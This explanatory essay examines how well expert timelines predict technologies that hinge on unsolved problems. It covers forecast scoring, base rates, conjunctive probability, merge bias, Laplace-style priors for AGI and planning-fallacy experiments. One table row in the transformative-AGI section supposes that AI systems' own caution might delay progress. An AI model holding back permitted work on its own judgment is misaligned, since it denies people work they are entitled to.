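# How reliable are expert timelines for technologies that depend on unsolved problems?

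## What a technology timeline claims and how it can be scored

A timeline forecast is a statement of when somebody will reach a milestone, an achievement that an outsider can check, such as a fusion plant that sells electricity or a working computer model of a human brain. Governments use such forecasts to set research budgets, companies to plan products, and scientists to choose what to work on. Often the milestone depends on an unresolved sub-problem, something nobody yet knows how to do, which makes the basis for an expert's date much less clear.

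A railway crew that can lay one kilometre of track a day will need about a hundred days to lay a hundred kilometres across flat country. Storms or a late delivery of rails may stretch that to 130 days, and a second crew working from the far end may cut it to 50. Once sixty kilometres are down, it is clear that forty remain. A mathematician trying to prove an open conjecture has no such rate to work from, because nobody knows what the steps are or how many there will be. Hiring a second mathematician does not halve the time, and after a year of failed attempts the proof may be a week or a century away.

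The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, was proved with very little warning. On August 12, 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the AI model Claude had made progress on a related problem but had not proved the hypothesis. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof developed with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics verified the proof the next day, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still put the likely date of a proof around 2035, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

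### Known work and discovery

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, call work like building a railway "grind" and work like proving a conjecture "insight". Plainer names are "known work" and "discovery". Known work already has a method, so how long it takes depends mainly on effort and money. Discovery requires finding a method first, so nobody can use a plan to work out how long it will take.

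They think people forecast known work fairly well. Project managers often estimate well how long a job will take, provided they are not directly involved in it, and predicted release dates for video games tend to be too early but seldom absurd. Their extreme example is Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, where the efforts of many engineers average out into a regular curve. New generations of chips also needed new methods, however, so Moore's law is not purely a case of known work. It suggests that many small discoveries can add up to a predictable pace, but it is little help in predicting when a single large discovery will happen.

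Armstrong and Sotala ask for much wider error bars on predictions of discoveries. They do allow some weak evidence, such as the age of the Riemann hypothesis, which they took as a hint that a proof was probably not imminent. They were right in 2012, when the proof was fourteen years away. The arrival of a technology can be harder to predict than the proof of a conjecture, because the designers of an unprecedented machine may not even know which discoveries they lack, whereas mathematicians knew exactly what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had to establish. If any one of several discoveries would be enough, the wait should be shorter, but Armstrong and Sotala want good grounds before anyone assumes that such alternatives exist.

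Most real projects combine known work with unsolved problems. If the railway has to cross a strait that no known bridge can span, a careful schedule for the other ninety-eight kilometres is almost useless for predicting the opening date. Armstrong and Sotala therefore accept a forecast based on known work only if the forecaster makes a good case that nothing else remains to be done. They found that this step is often missing from the popular argument that human-level AI will arrive once computers match the brain on some measure, such as operations per second.

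Engineers grade how much of a design is still unproven on an official scale, the technology readiness level (TRL). NASA devised it in the 1970s, and defence agencies and the European Union's research programmes later adopted versions of it. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle. Level 3 requires an experiment showing that the concept can work, level 6 a prototype that has worked in realistic conditions, and level 9 a system that has worked in actual use. The levels show the order of progress, but the time needed to move from one to the next varies. A design may climb from 3 to 6 in two years, or never leave 3 because nobody makes the discovery it needs. Researchers can use cost records to check whether programmes that start at low levels also overrun by more.

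### What counts as arrival

To score a forecast, people must agree on what event it predicts. Some forecasts are clear enough to score as written, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Others have to be interpreted first. Armstrong and Sotala mention a forecast that put an AI "Omega point" in 2040, but readers have to search the text to learn what that term does and doesn't mean.

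Even in mathematics, whether a forecast is correct can depend on its wording. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each. According to MathWorld, the institute will not consider a solution until it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it, so in late November 2026 the institute still listed the problem as "Active". A correct forecast of the prize date is therefore at least two years later than a correct forecast of the proof date. Wording matters for the Yang–Mills problem in a different way, because an AI-generated construction has settled the existence half, while the other half, the mass gap, remains open.

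Such details can decide who was right. Forecasters' combined estimate for Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* was 58%. The question resolves yes if a proof is enough, but the two-year wait for the prize would have ruled that out if the question had required one. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), another Metaculus question about the Millennium problems, also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge worked with Claude and guided part of the search, so their proof, the most famous yet found with AI, may well not count.

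### The forms a forecast takes

At one point, the seventeen forecasters on that last question gave a median date of December 2035, meaning they thought the milestone was as likely as not to arrive by then. The middle half of their distribution ran from before 2030 to August 2045. They gave a 26.5% chance of arrival before 2030 and a 7.3% chance of arrival after January 2070. Most published forecasts include only one of these figures.

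A forecast that gives a single date is the easiest to score. Its error is the number of years between that date and the milestone's arrival, and it was too early if the milestone came later than forecast and too late if it came sooner. But it can be hard to tell what the date meant. To compare old forecasts of AI, Armstrong and Sotala had to reduce each to one year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster assigned a 50% chance, or the median estimate from a group of experts. They had to make judgement calls on phrases like "within thirty years", which may describe a range or a deadline.

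A range of dates needs a stated confidence. If a forecaster gives many ranges at 80% confidence, about eight in ten should contain the true date. If two forecasters both achieve this, the one with narrower ranges is more useful. Informal ranges can be narrower than they sound. The number theorist Larry Washington once told a colleague about ten years younger that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved "in your lifetime but not in mine". Both men were in good health, so this left a window of roughly a decade. The colleague, who tells the story in Computational Complexity's *Problem X won't be solved in MY lifetime* (2022), was sceptical that the prediction could be so precise.

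A single outcome can't refute a forecast that gives the probability of a technology arriving by a certain date, unless that probability was 0% or 100%. Assessing such forecasts therefore requires many of them. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels. Weather forecasters can check this daily, but someone who predicts a milestone thirty years ahead may never get the chance. Armstrong and Sotala count the lack of prompt feedback among the main reasons to expect poor judgement from experts.

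Some timelines are conditional on funding, such as "twenty years, given a billion dollars a year". *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) treats conditional statements as valid but narrower predictions. Such a forecast can't be scored if the money never comes. If only half of it comes, the forecaster can blame any delay on the shortfall, so the forecast must specify the sum and the starting date in advance.

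Running forecasts are also hard to score because they change over time, and a scorer who chooses the date afterwards can make the same forecasters look good or bad. In July 2026 the Metaculus date for the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s, and Mowshowitz warns that the later figure of 2035 was probably out of date too, because many forecasters do not update their numbers. After the proof, the probability on a betting market that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. (P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.) Mowshowitz thought that 5% was too low and that the jump was an overreaction.

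### Ten forecasts scored

Suppose in 2000 ten experts each forecast a different milestone, giving a median date and the probability that it would arrive by the end of 2015. Someone scores the forecasts at the end of 2025. The numbers are invented, and a plus sign means the milestone came after the median date.

| Milestone | Median date | Chance by end of 2015 | Arrival | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
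| A | 2005 | 90% | 2004 | −1 |
| B | 2006 | 90% | 2011 | +5 |
| C | 2007 | 90% | 2013 | +6 |
| D | 2008 | 90% | 2019 | +11 |
| E | 2008 | 90% | not yet | at least +18 |
| F | 2010 | 60% | 2008 | −2 |
| G | 2011 | 60% | 2014 | +3 |
| H | 2012 | 60% | 2021 | +9 |
| I | 2012 | 60% | 2018 | +6 |
| J | 2013 | 60% | not yet | at least +13 |

Five experts gave their milestones a 90% chance of arriving by 2015, and three of the five (60%) did. Another five gave theirs a 60% chance, and two of the five (40%) did. The experts were overconfident at both levels. A common summary of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where arrival counts as 1, non-arrival counts as 0, and a lower score is better. These experts scored 0.305, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

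Forecasters can give ranges that are too narrow and still miss equally often in both directions, in which case they should widen the ranges and keep the median dates. Here eight of the ten median dates were too early, where good calibration would give about five, so the dates themselves should move later. With only ten cases, however, well-calibrated forecasts of independent milestones would still produce eight or more median dates that were too early about one time in eighteen.

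### Open milestones and remembered forecasts

Milestones E and J have not happened yet, so the average error depends on how the scorer treats them. Dropping them gives an average of 4.6 years. Counting them at the smallest errors still possible gives 6.8 years, and the true average can only be higher. The median error is a safer measure because it stays at 6 years however late E and J turn out to be.

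With recent long-range forecasts the bias runs the other way, because a collection that includes only finished cases will mostly contain problems solved earlier than forecast. Some time before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, a Metaculus question linked from isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) showed the median dates of 21 forecasters, which were December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis and September 2072 for P versus NP. The first date turned out to be 33 years too late. The second may prove too early or too late, but until September 2072 it can be scored only if the problem is solved before then.

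In 2010 Arbesman and Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that P versus NP had a roughly 50% chance of being solved by 2024, based on how long 18 solved mathematical problems had taken. A reader objected that the sample excluded unsolved problems. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 of them solved and 84 open. The simplest model they could fit gives each conjecture a 1% chance of proof per year, so the average time to proof is 100 years and the chance of a proof within *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.01*t*). They estimated a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. The problem was still open in late November 2026.

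One miss at 41% proves little, but the number itself looks wrong. The problem dates from 1971, and putting the 53 years from then to 2024 into the formula gives exactly 41%. But by 2012, the first 41 of those years had already passed without a proof. With a constant yearly chance, only the remaining twelve years count, and they give 11%. Hisano and Sornette say they also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, which could raise the figure, but the match suggests that they mistakenly included the years that had already passed.

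They acknowledge that conjectures resolved within a few years rarely become famous enough for a list, so the recorded waits are probably too long. They conclude that there is too little evidence, and mathematics changes too much, for a firm answer.

Fame distorts the record of forecasts in the same way. In 1989 Washington said that Fermat's Last Theorem would fall within ten years, and Andrew Wiles published the completed proof in 1995. Computational Complexity retells this forecast because it came true. People retell the forecasts that David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of the day, made in a 1920 lecture because they were wrong. According to *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider*, Hilbert hoped to live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, thought the youngest in the audience might see Fermat's theorem settled, and said that nobody in the hall would live to see a proof that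 2 to the power √2 is transcendental (not the root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients). That proof came about ten years later, Fermat's theorem took 75 years, and the Riemann hypothesis took 106, the reverse of the order Hilbert expected. Neither story helps to estimate how often mathematicians are right, because nobody retells a forecast that missed by four years. A fair sample has to include every forecast from a source chosen without regard to how its forecasts turned out.

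### Reference classes

A scored record is useful for a new forecast only if the old cases resemble the new one. Forecasters group past cases they judge similar enough into a reference class and take from it a base rate, which is how often the event happened in those cases. Armstrong and colleagues discuss this method as the "outside view" and cite evidence that it improves accuracy in at least some fields, but they observe that people rarely justify the grouping beyond saying that the cases seem alike.

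At the end of 2025, a forecaster could have used Hisano and Sornette's conjectures to put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at 1% a year. The Millennium problems gave a similar figure. In the quarter-century since the Clay institute had named them, mathematicians had solved one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, a rate of about 0.6% a year for each open problem. Both reference classes made a proof in 2026 very unlikely. The Riemann proof alone does not refute the 1% estimate, because unlikely events sometimes happen. But in September of the same year OpenAI also announced a solution to a third Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which the Clay institute described as "apparently" settled. Nearly all the cases in both classes came from a time when people worked without capable AI, and a forecaster who used them was assuming that capable AI would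 not change the rate.

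## What probability theory says about milestones with several unsolved parts

A base rate like the 1% a year that Hisano and Sornette found for conjectures applies to a single open problem, but most technologies require solving several. A working computer model of a brain, for instance, needs a way to scan the tissue, a way to turn the scans into a model, and a computer large enough to run it. A forecast for such a milestone is conjunctive, meaning that several conditions must all hold.

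### The latest part sets the date

If teams work on all the parts at once, the milestone arrives when they solve the last one. Its arrival time is therefore the latest of the parts' times, and the chance that it has arrived by year *t* is the chance that every part has. If the parts are independent, so that news about one would not change a forecast for another, that chance is a product:

P(milestone by *t*) = P(part 1 by *t*) × P(part 2 by *t*) × P(part 3 by *t*)

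Suppose a milestone has three independent parts, and an expert correctly gives each a median of 10 years. Suppose also that researchers have the same chance of solving a part in every year it stays open, about 6.7%. The waiting time for each part then follows an exponential distribution. The chance of solving a given part within *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/10), which is 50% by year 10 and 75% by year 20.

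Suppose a milestone depends on three unsolved problems, each with a 50% chance of being solved by year 10. Assume that the problems are independent and that each one's chance of being solved in a given year, if it is still unsolved, stays constant. The chance that all three are solved by year 10 is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. For the milestone to reach 50%, each part has to reach about 79.4% (0.794³ ≈ 0.5), which takes 22.8 years. An expert who is right about every part but answers "about ten years" for the whole puts the 50% date almost 13 years too early.

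If the expert has overlooked a fourth part that is no harder than the others, the milestone's median rises from 22.8 to 26.5 years. Each further part adds less, and ten parts give a median of only 39 years. A hard overlooked part has a much larger effect. If its median is 50 years, the milestone's median rises to about 55, and the forecasts for the other three parts hardly affect it.

### Shared causes and alternative routes

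The parts of a technology are rarely independent. A new microscope may help with two of them, and a budget cut may delay all three. If the parts are perfectly correlated, one discovery solves all three and the median returns to 10 years. If the expert thinks perfect correlation and independence are equally likely, the median is 16.5 years.

Alternative routes also shorten the wait. Suppose each of the three parts has two independent routes, each with a median of 10 years. The chance that neither route to a part has succeeded by year 10 is 25%, so each part has a 75% chance of being ready by then, and the milestone has a 42% chance. The milestone's median falls to 11.4 years, which almost cancels the effect of needing three parts. Slower second routes help less. If each has a median of 40 years, the milestone's median falls only to 18.2 years.

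| Arrangement (each part or route has a median of 10 years) | Chance by year 10 | Chance by year 20 | Median in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part | 50% | 75% | 10 |
| Three independent parts | 12.5% | 42% | 22.8 |
| Four independent parts | 6.3% | 32% | 26.5 |
| Three perfectly correlated parts | 50% | 75% | 10 |
| Three parts with two routes each | 42% | 82% | 11.4 |
| Three parts, one after another | 3.3% | 16% | 38.6 |

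### Parts in series and the merge bias

The last row of the table is for parts in series, where nobody can start on one until the previous one is finished. The total time is then the sum of the three waits, rather than the longest one. The medians can't be added to get the median total. They sum to 30 years, but the chance of finishing by then is only 34%. Exponential waits have a long tail, so the average wait for a part is 14.4 years, well above its median of 10. The average total is the sum of these averages, 43.3 years.

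Large projects mix the two arrangements, with some chains of tasks running side by side and meeting at shared milestones. PERT, a planning method that the US Navy developed in the late 1950s, estimates the total duration from the critical path, the chain with the longest expected duration. This leaves out the chance that some other chain will finish last. In the example with three parallel parts, each chain takes 14.4 years on average, so PERT would give an estimate of 14.4 years for a milestone that takes 26.4 years on average.

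Schedulers call this error the merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, part of a guide from the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. A milestone that needs both has a 36% chance, and adding a third such test lowers it to 22%. The guide also describes a Coast Guard ship whose delivery milestone had 57 tasks leading directly into it and was already five days late. In the schedule, 3,920 activities remained, but managers had listed only one risk and had not run a simulation. If the 57 tasks were independent and each had a 99% chance of finishing on time, the milestone would have a 56% chance.

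The size of the bias depends on the network. PERT works reasonably well for a single chain, according to the Project Management Institute's *Project schedule risk analysis*, but almost every real schedule has parallel chains. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a project whose manager would have thought the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. The bias is worst when several chains have similar averages and large uncertainty, conditions that also roughly describe a technology with several unsolved problems. Better formulas reduce the bias but don't remove it. The two proposed in *On the Expected Duration of PERT Type Networks* still give estimates that are too short.

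The usual remedy is simulation. A computer draws a random duration for every task, calculates the finishing date, and repeats this thousands of times. Anders Sandberg's simulation of when whole brain emulation might arrive is an example. Simulation corrects the arithmetic, but somebody still has to supply the distribution of durations for each task, and for a discovery there may be little to base it on.

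### What a long failure tells a forecaster

The hazard rate of a problem is the chance that somebody solves it in the coming year, given that it is still open. In the worked example the hazard rate is constant and known, so a part that has been unsolved for 40 years still has a 50% chance of being solved in the next ten. In practice nobody knows the rate, and 40 years of failure is evidence that it is low.

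A simple rule turns that evidence into a number. If a problem has been open for *T* years, its chance of being solved in the next *t* years is

*t* / (*T* + *t*)

A problem that has been open for 40 years thus has a 10/50, or 20%, chance of being solved in the next ten years and a 50% chance in the next 40. If it is still unsolved after ten years, the chance for the following decade drops to 10/60, or about 17%.

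Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, derive this from Pierre-Simon Laplace's older rule, which gives the next trial a 1/(*N* + 2) chance of success after *N* failures and no successes. Time has no natural division into trials, so the answer depends on the trial length chosen. Sevilla and Erdil imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Counting the decade as one trial gives a 67% chance of another decade without an earthquake, while counting each year as a trial gives 52%. As the trials become shorter, the answer approaches 50%, which is what the time-invariant rule gives for *T* = 10 and *t* = 10.

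The same formula follows from treating the hazard rate λ as unknown, with every value equally likely at the start. After *T* years of failure, each value has a weight proportional to e^(−λ*T*), because a problem with a high rate would probably have been solved already. For a given λ, the chance of a further *t* years of failure is e^(−λ*t*), and its weighted average over all values of λ is *T*/(*T* + *t*). The chance of a solution within those *t* years is therefore *t*/(*T* + *t*).

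P versus NP was 41 years old in 2012, so the rule gives a 23% chance of a solution by 2024, about twice the chance from a constant 1% a year. For the Riemann hypothesis, as of the end of 2025, the rule gives a 0.6% chance of a solution in 2026.

If three independent parts have each been open for 40 years, each has a 20% chance of being solved in the next decade, and the chance of solving all three is 0.8%. The median wait for all three is 154 years, compared with 91 years if each part had a known constant rate of being solved and the same 40-year median. The wait is longer when the rates are unknown because at least one part may be very hard.

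The rule needs several assumptions, and most of them are doubtful for research:

- The rate is constant, so effort and tools neither improve nor decline.
- A solution exists, since the formula approaches 100% if *t* is long enough.
- The forecaster knows when serious work began.
- Nothing else is known about the problem's difficulty.

The last assumption causes the largest errors when *T* is short. One year after researchers start work on a fusion plant, the rule gives them a 50% chance of success in the second year. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues more generally that Laplace's formula tends to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events, because it gives the first trial a 50% chance. When effort has been growing, however, the rule underestimates the chance of success. If most of the work on a 40-year-old problem has taken place in the last five years, the 40 years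 of failure are weaker evidence than they look.

An in-progress experiment was designed to test Laplace's rule of succession on open mathematical conjectures by comparing its forecasts with results after three, five and ten years. The test depends on conjectures being resolved at a constant rate, which capable AI has since changed.

### Davidson's priors for AI

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) is the most detailed attempt to apply this reasoning to AI. Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecasts the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and has since learned only how much time, labour and computing power have gone into AI and that AGI has not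 arrived.

AGI research had gone 64 years without success by 2020, so Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects that figure because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten. He replaces the 50% with a lower "first-trial probability", his estimate of how likely the first year of research was to succeed.

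In the version he mostly uses, a first-trial probability of 1/*N* becomes 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* years of failure. This is the same as using the rule for long-unsolved problems as if researchers had already failed for *N* − 1 years before 1956. With his central first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance by 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. With 1/100 it is 8.9%, and with 1/1000 it is 1.5%.

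To choose the value, Davidson looks at four reference classes. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, for which he lists 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. He adjusts for the bias in listing only successes. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, with about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, but he considers them the least relevant. He uses the other two classes, technologies that transformed work and society and technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, to keep the estimate from going too high.

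He then measures effort in two other ways. When a trial is a fixed percentage increase in total research labour instead of a calendar year, the central figure rises to 8%, because the field was growing fast and many such trials would fit into the years to 2036. When a trial is an increase in computing power, the figure is 15%. He combines the three definitions and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built, which gives 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025, the 8% falls to 4.6%.

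Davidson also tries versions in which AGI needs several independent achievements. This raises his probability from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. He holds the chance of success within the first hundred years fixed, so adding achievements moves probability from the early decades to the later ones. He doesn't assume that any particular number of achievements are still missing. His isolated forecaster knows only that at least one is, whereas in the worked example all three parts are known to be unsolved.

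The forecast depends largely on the probability assigned to the first trial. Starting from 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364, so a low forecast mostly reflects the forecaster's initial view that AGI would be very hard. Davidson says as much, and describes his own arguments for the 1/300 as fairly weak. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the method, argued that AI research has no identifiable "first trial" whose probability anyone could sensibly estimate, and called the result useless. That goes too far, since the first-trial probability can be restated as a median time to success, and it is reasonable to ask how long similar projects usually take.

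A more serious limitation is that Davidson leaves out evidence that someone isolated since 1956 would not have seen, such as GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. He does this deliberately, to give forecasters a starting point they can adjust, and he acknowledges that some people consider this evidence the most important. After several years of rapid progress, that evidence should outweigh the count of failed years.

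### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

The opposite approach is to list what has to happen and estimate the probability of each condition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, did this for AI that can do nearly all human work cheaply. This demanding definition excludes both superhuman AI that is too expensive for general use and cheap AI with large gaps in its abilities. They gave each condition a probability assuming the earlier ones had been met.

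| Condition, to be met by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn tasks quickly enough | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for human-level work | 16% |
| Companies can build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
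| Caution by AI systems themselves does not delay it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| A pandemic does not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

The first five multiply to about 1%, the last five to 38%, and all ten to 0.4%.

The product is very sensitive to small changes in the estimates when they all go in the same direction. Halving the chance of failure at every step, so that a 60% chance of success becomes 80% and a 90% chance becomes 95%, raises the product to 12%, thirty times the original figure. Few people could say with confidence which set of ten estimates was more accurate.

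One reader objected in a reply that the case required every part to succeed, even though success in one area can make up for failure in another. For instance, much better algorithms would need fewer chips. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. That gives 1 in 32, when the right answer for symmetrical quantities is 1 in 2. The critic later conceded that the section on running costs does allow for algorithms more efficient than the brain.

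Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their numbers already account for such links. They agreed that AI progress, running costs and chip production are strongly correlated, and said their 46% for chips and power would have been much lower if they had not assumed success at the earlier steps. Multiplying probabilities that each assume the earlier steps succeeded is correct, but it is hard to check whether they raised each number enough.

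The first three steps may overlap. When asked what the 60% for algorithms meant, the forecasters said it was the chance of having algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. If the 60% already assumes realistic time and computing power, then multiplying it by 40% for learning speed and 16% for running costs partly counts the same obstacles again.

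### The multiple stage fallacy

Critics call this pattern of error the "multiple stage fallacy." Arbital's article of that name illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages. Assuming a 50% chance at each stage, Silver put Trump's chance of the nomination at about 2%, but Trump won it the following year.

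The main problem is ignoring the correlation between stages. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, argues that Silver probably failed to imagine how his view of Trump would have changed after several victories. He adds that even people who know to use conditional probabilities find it hard to adjust far enough for events that are still hypothetical.

In the version of the worked example with an even chance that one discovery solves all three parts, each part on its own still has a 50% chance of being solved by year 10. But if the first part has been solved, the chance for the second rises to 75%, and if both have been solved, the chance for the third is 83%. The correct chance of solving all three is the product of 50%, 75% and 83%, which is 31%, rather than the 12.5% that comes from using 50% three times.

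People who have learned to distrust extreme probabilities are reluctant to give a step 98%, even when it is justified, and this hedging compounds across steps. If a forecaster never goes above 90%, splitting a near-certain event into ten steps lowers its estimated probability to 35% or less, and adding more steps lowers it further. Psychologists have found that people usually make the opposite error and overestimate joint probabilities. A reader who knows that research may therefore find a long list of hedged steps more convincing than it should be.

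Neglecting alternative routes is a separate mistake, since a step that researchers can bypass does not belong in the product. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list five events that could derail progress but none that could speed it up, such as a government crash programme. A forecaster who accepted all ten of their probabilities, but saw a 5% chance that something outside the list would bring transformative AGI by 2043 anyway, would put the overall chance at 5.4%.

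Multiplication is still valid, because the probability that several things all happen is exactly the product of the conditional probabilities. A forecaster who refuses to break a milestone into parts may simply forget some of them. Lists of steps are usually incomplete, particularly for discoveries, and every omitted requirement makes the product too high. In the worked example, the overlooked fourth part halves the chance of success by year 10. Counting routes can go wrong too, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works, so someone who is slightly too generous to each route, or who lists variants of one idea as separate routes, can make almost anything look likely.

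The lower an estimate is, the more an overlooked route matters compared with an overlooked requirement. Adding a requirement with an 80% chance would lower Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' result from 0.4% to 0.32%, and no number of further requirements could lower it by more than 0.4 percentage points. An overlooked route could raise it by many times that amount. Their argument gives good reasons to expect delays between the invention of AGI and its cheap, general use, but it can't support a figure as low as 0.4% without a much stronger case that no other route exists.

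## Experiments on how people estimate multi-step tasks

A forecaster can combine the probabilities of several steps correctly and still start from poor estimates of each step. Psychologists have measured how people estimate the time needed for tasks with several steps, mostly by asking students when they will finish an assignment or how long they need to get ready for an evening out. People already know how to do these tasks, so the experiments show how much error remains when nothing has to be discovered.

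### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take even after repeatedly missing their own schedules. They called this the planning fallacy. In their account, most people forecast by thinking through the parts of the job at hand rather than asking how long such jobs usually take. This leads to dates that are too early because people underrate the chance that at least one thing will go wrong. A builder, for example, finishes on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or unusual weather. Adding a safety margin seldom helps enough, since people tend to keep the new figure too close to the old one.

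In the first of five studies in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross had an interviewer phone 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of the submission date, a date if everything went as well as it could, and a date if everything went as badly as it could. The best estimates averaged 34 days, but the 33 students who submitted within two semesters took an average of 55.5. Of all 37 students, 11 met their best estimate, and only 18 finished by their worst-case date.

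The next three studies used smaller tasks. In one, 104 students each named two tasks they meant to finish within a week, one academic and one not, such as repairing a bicycle. After the week, almost half of the tasks were unfinished.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis, if all went well | 27.4 | 55.5 | 10.8% |
| Thesis, best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
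| Thesis, if all went badly | 48.6 | 55.5 | 48.7% |
| Academic task planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Other task planned for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| School project due within about two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |
| One-hour computer exercise | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |

The students were also much too confident. On average, they were 74% certain of meeting their dates for the academic tasks, but only 37% met them. For the school projects, they were 84% certain, but only 44% met their dates.

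The students' predictions were still informative, since those who predicted a later thesis submission usually did submit later. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Asking for a worst case cut the average bias from 22 days to 7, but the average error stayed at about 23 days because some students were now far too pessimistic. Correcting a group's bias may therefore not make individual forecasts any more accurate.

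### Judging "all of these" and "any of these"

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation relied on an experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973). Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Suppose the first pays if the player draws a red ball from a bag that is half red, and the second pays if the player draws red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing the ball each time. The second gamble wins only 48% of the time, but it looks better to anyone whose estimate stays near the 90% chance for a single draw. If the second gamble instead requires at least one red ball in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red, it wins 52% of the time but looks worse to anyone whose estimate stays near 10%.

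Bar-Hillel's participants overestimated the chance that all of several events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. For a technology with several unsolved parts, the first mistake makes a estimated date too early. The second can make it too early or too late, because people underestimate both the chance that something will go wrong and the chance that one of several alternative routes will work. So these experiments don't show whether estimates will generally be too early or too late for a milestone that has both unsolved parts and alternative routes.

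Wording matters too. Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, from 1994, holds that people judge the description of an event and not the event itself. They go by the evidence that comes to mind for each description, which the theory calls its support, *s*. The judged probability of *A* as against its alternative *B* is

*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

Spelling out the components of hypothesis *A* reminds people of cases they would have overlooked, which raises its support. Suppose a manager's support is 3 for "the project will be late" and 7 for "the project will be on time", which gives a judged 30% chance of delay. A colleague rewords the first as "late because of a strike, a failed test, a lost supplier or anything else". If that raises its support to 5, the judged chance of delay becomes 5/12, or 42%, although the event is the same.

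Listing examples of an event can also lower its estimated probability. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, describes a 2004 experiment in which people gave a lower probability to "death due to pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to "death due to disease". They probably concentrated on the listed diseases and neglected the rest. A long list of ways a technology might fail or succeed can therefore shift a forecast without adding evidence, and the direction of the shift depends partly on which items the writer chose.

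### Whether listing the steps helps

In *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, Moher names an incomplete idea of a task's steps as one possible cause of the planning fallacy. If people forget some of the steps, listing them first, which psychologists call "unpacking", should lengthen their estimates. In 2004, Kruger and Evans asked some people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping and had others list the people they were buying for before estimating. The second group gave longer estimates.

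Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that the result depends on which steps are listed. They showed 152 students at the University of Trento a plain text and a formatted version, and asked how many minutes they would need to format the first to match the second. The average estimate, adjusted for computer skills, was 9.7 minutes. It fell to 6.3 when the question mentioned italics and bold type, which are quick to add, and rose to 11.5 when it mentioned special phonetic characters, which are slow, though only the fall was clearly more than chance.

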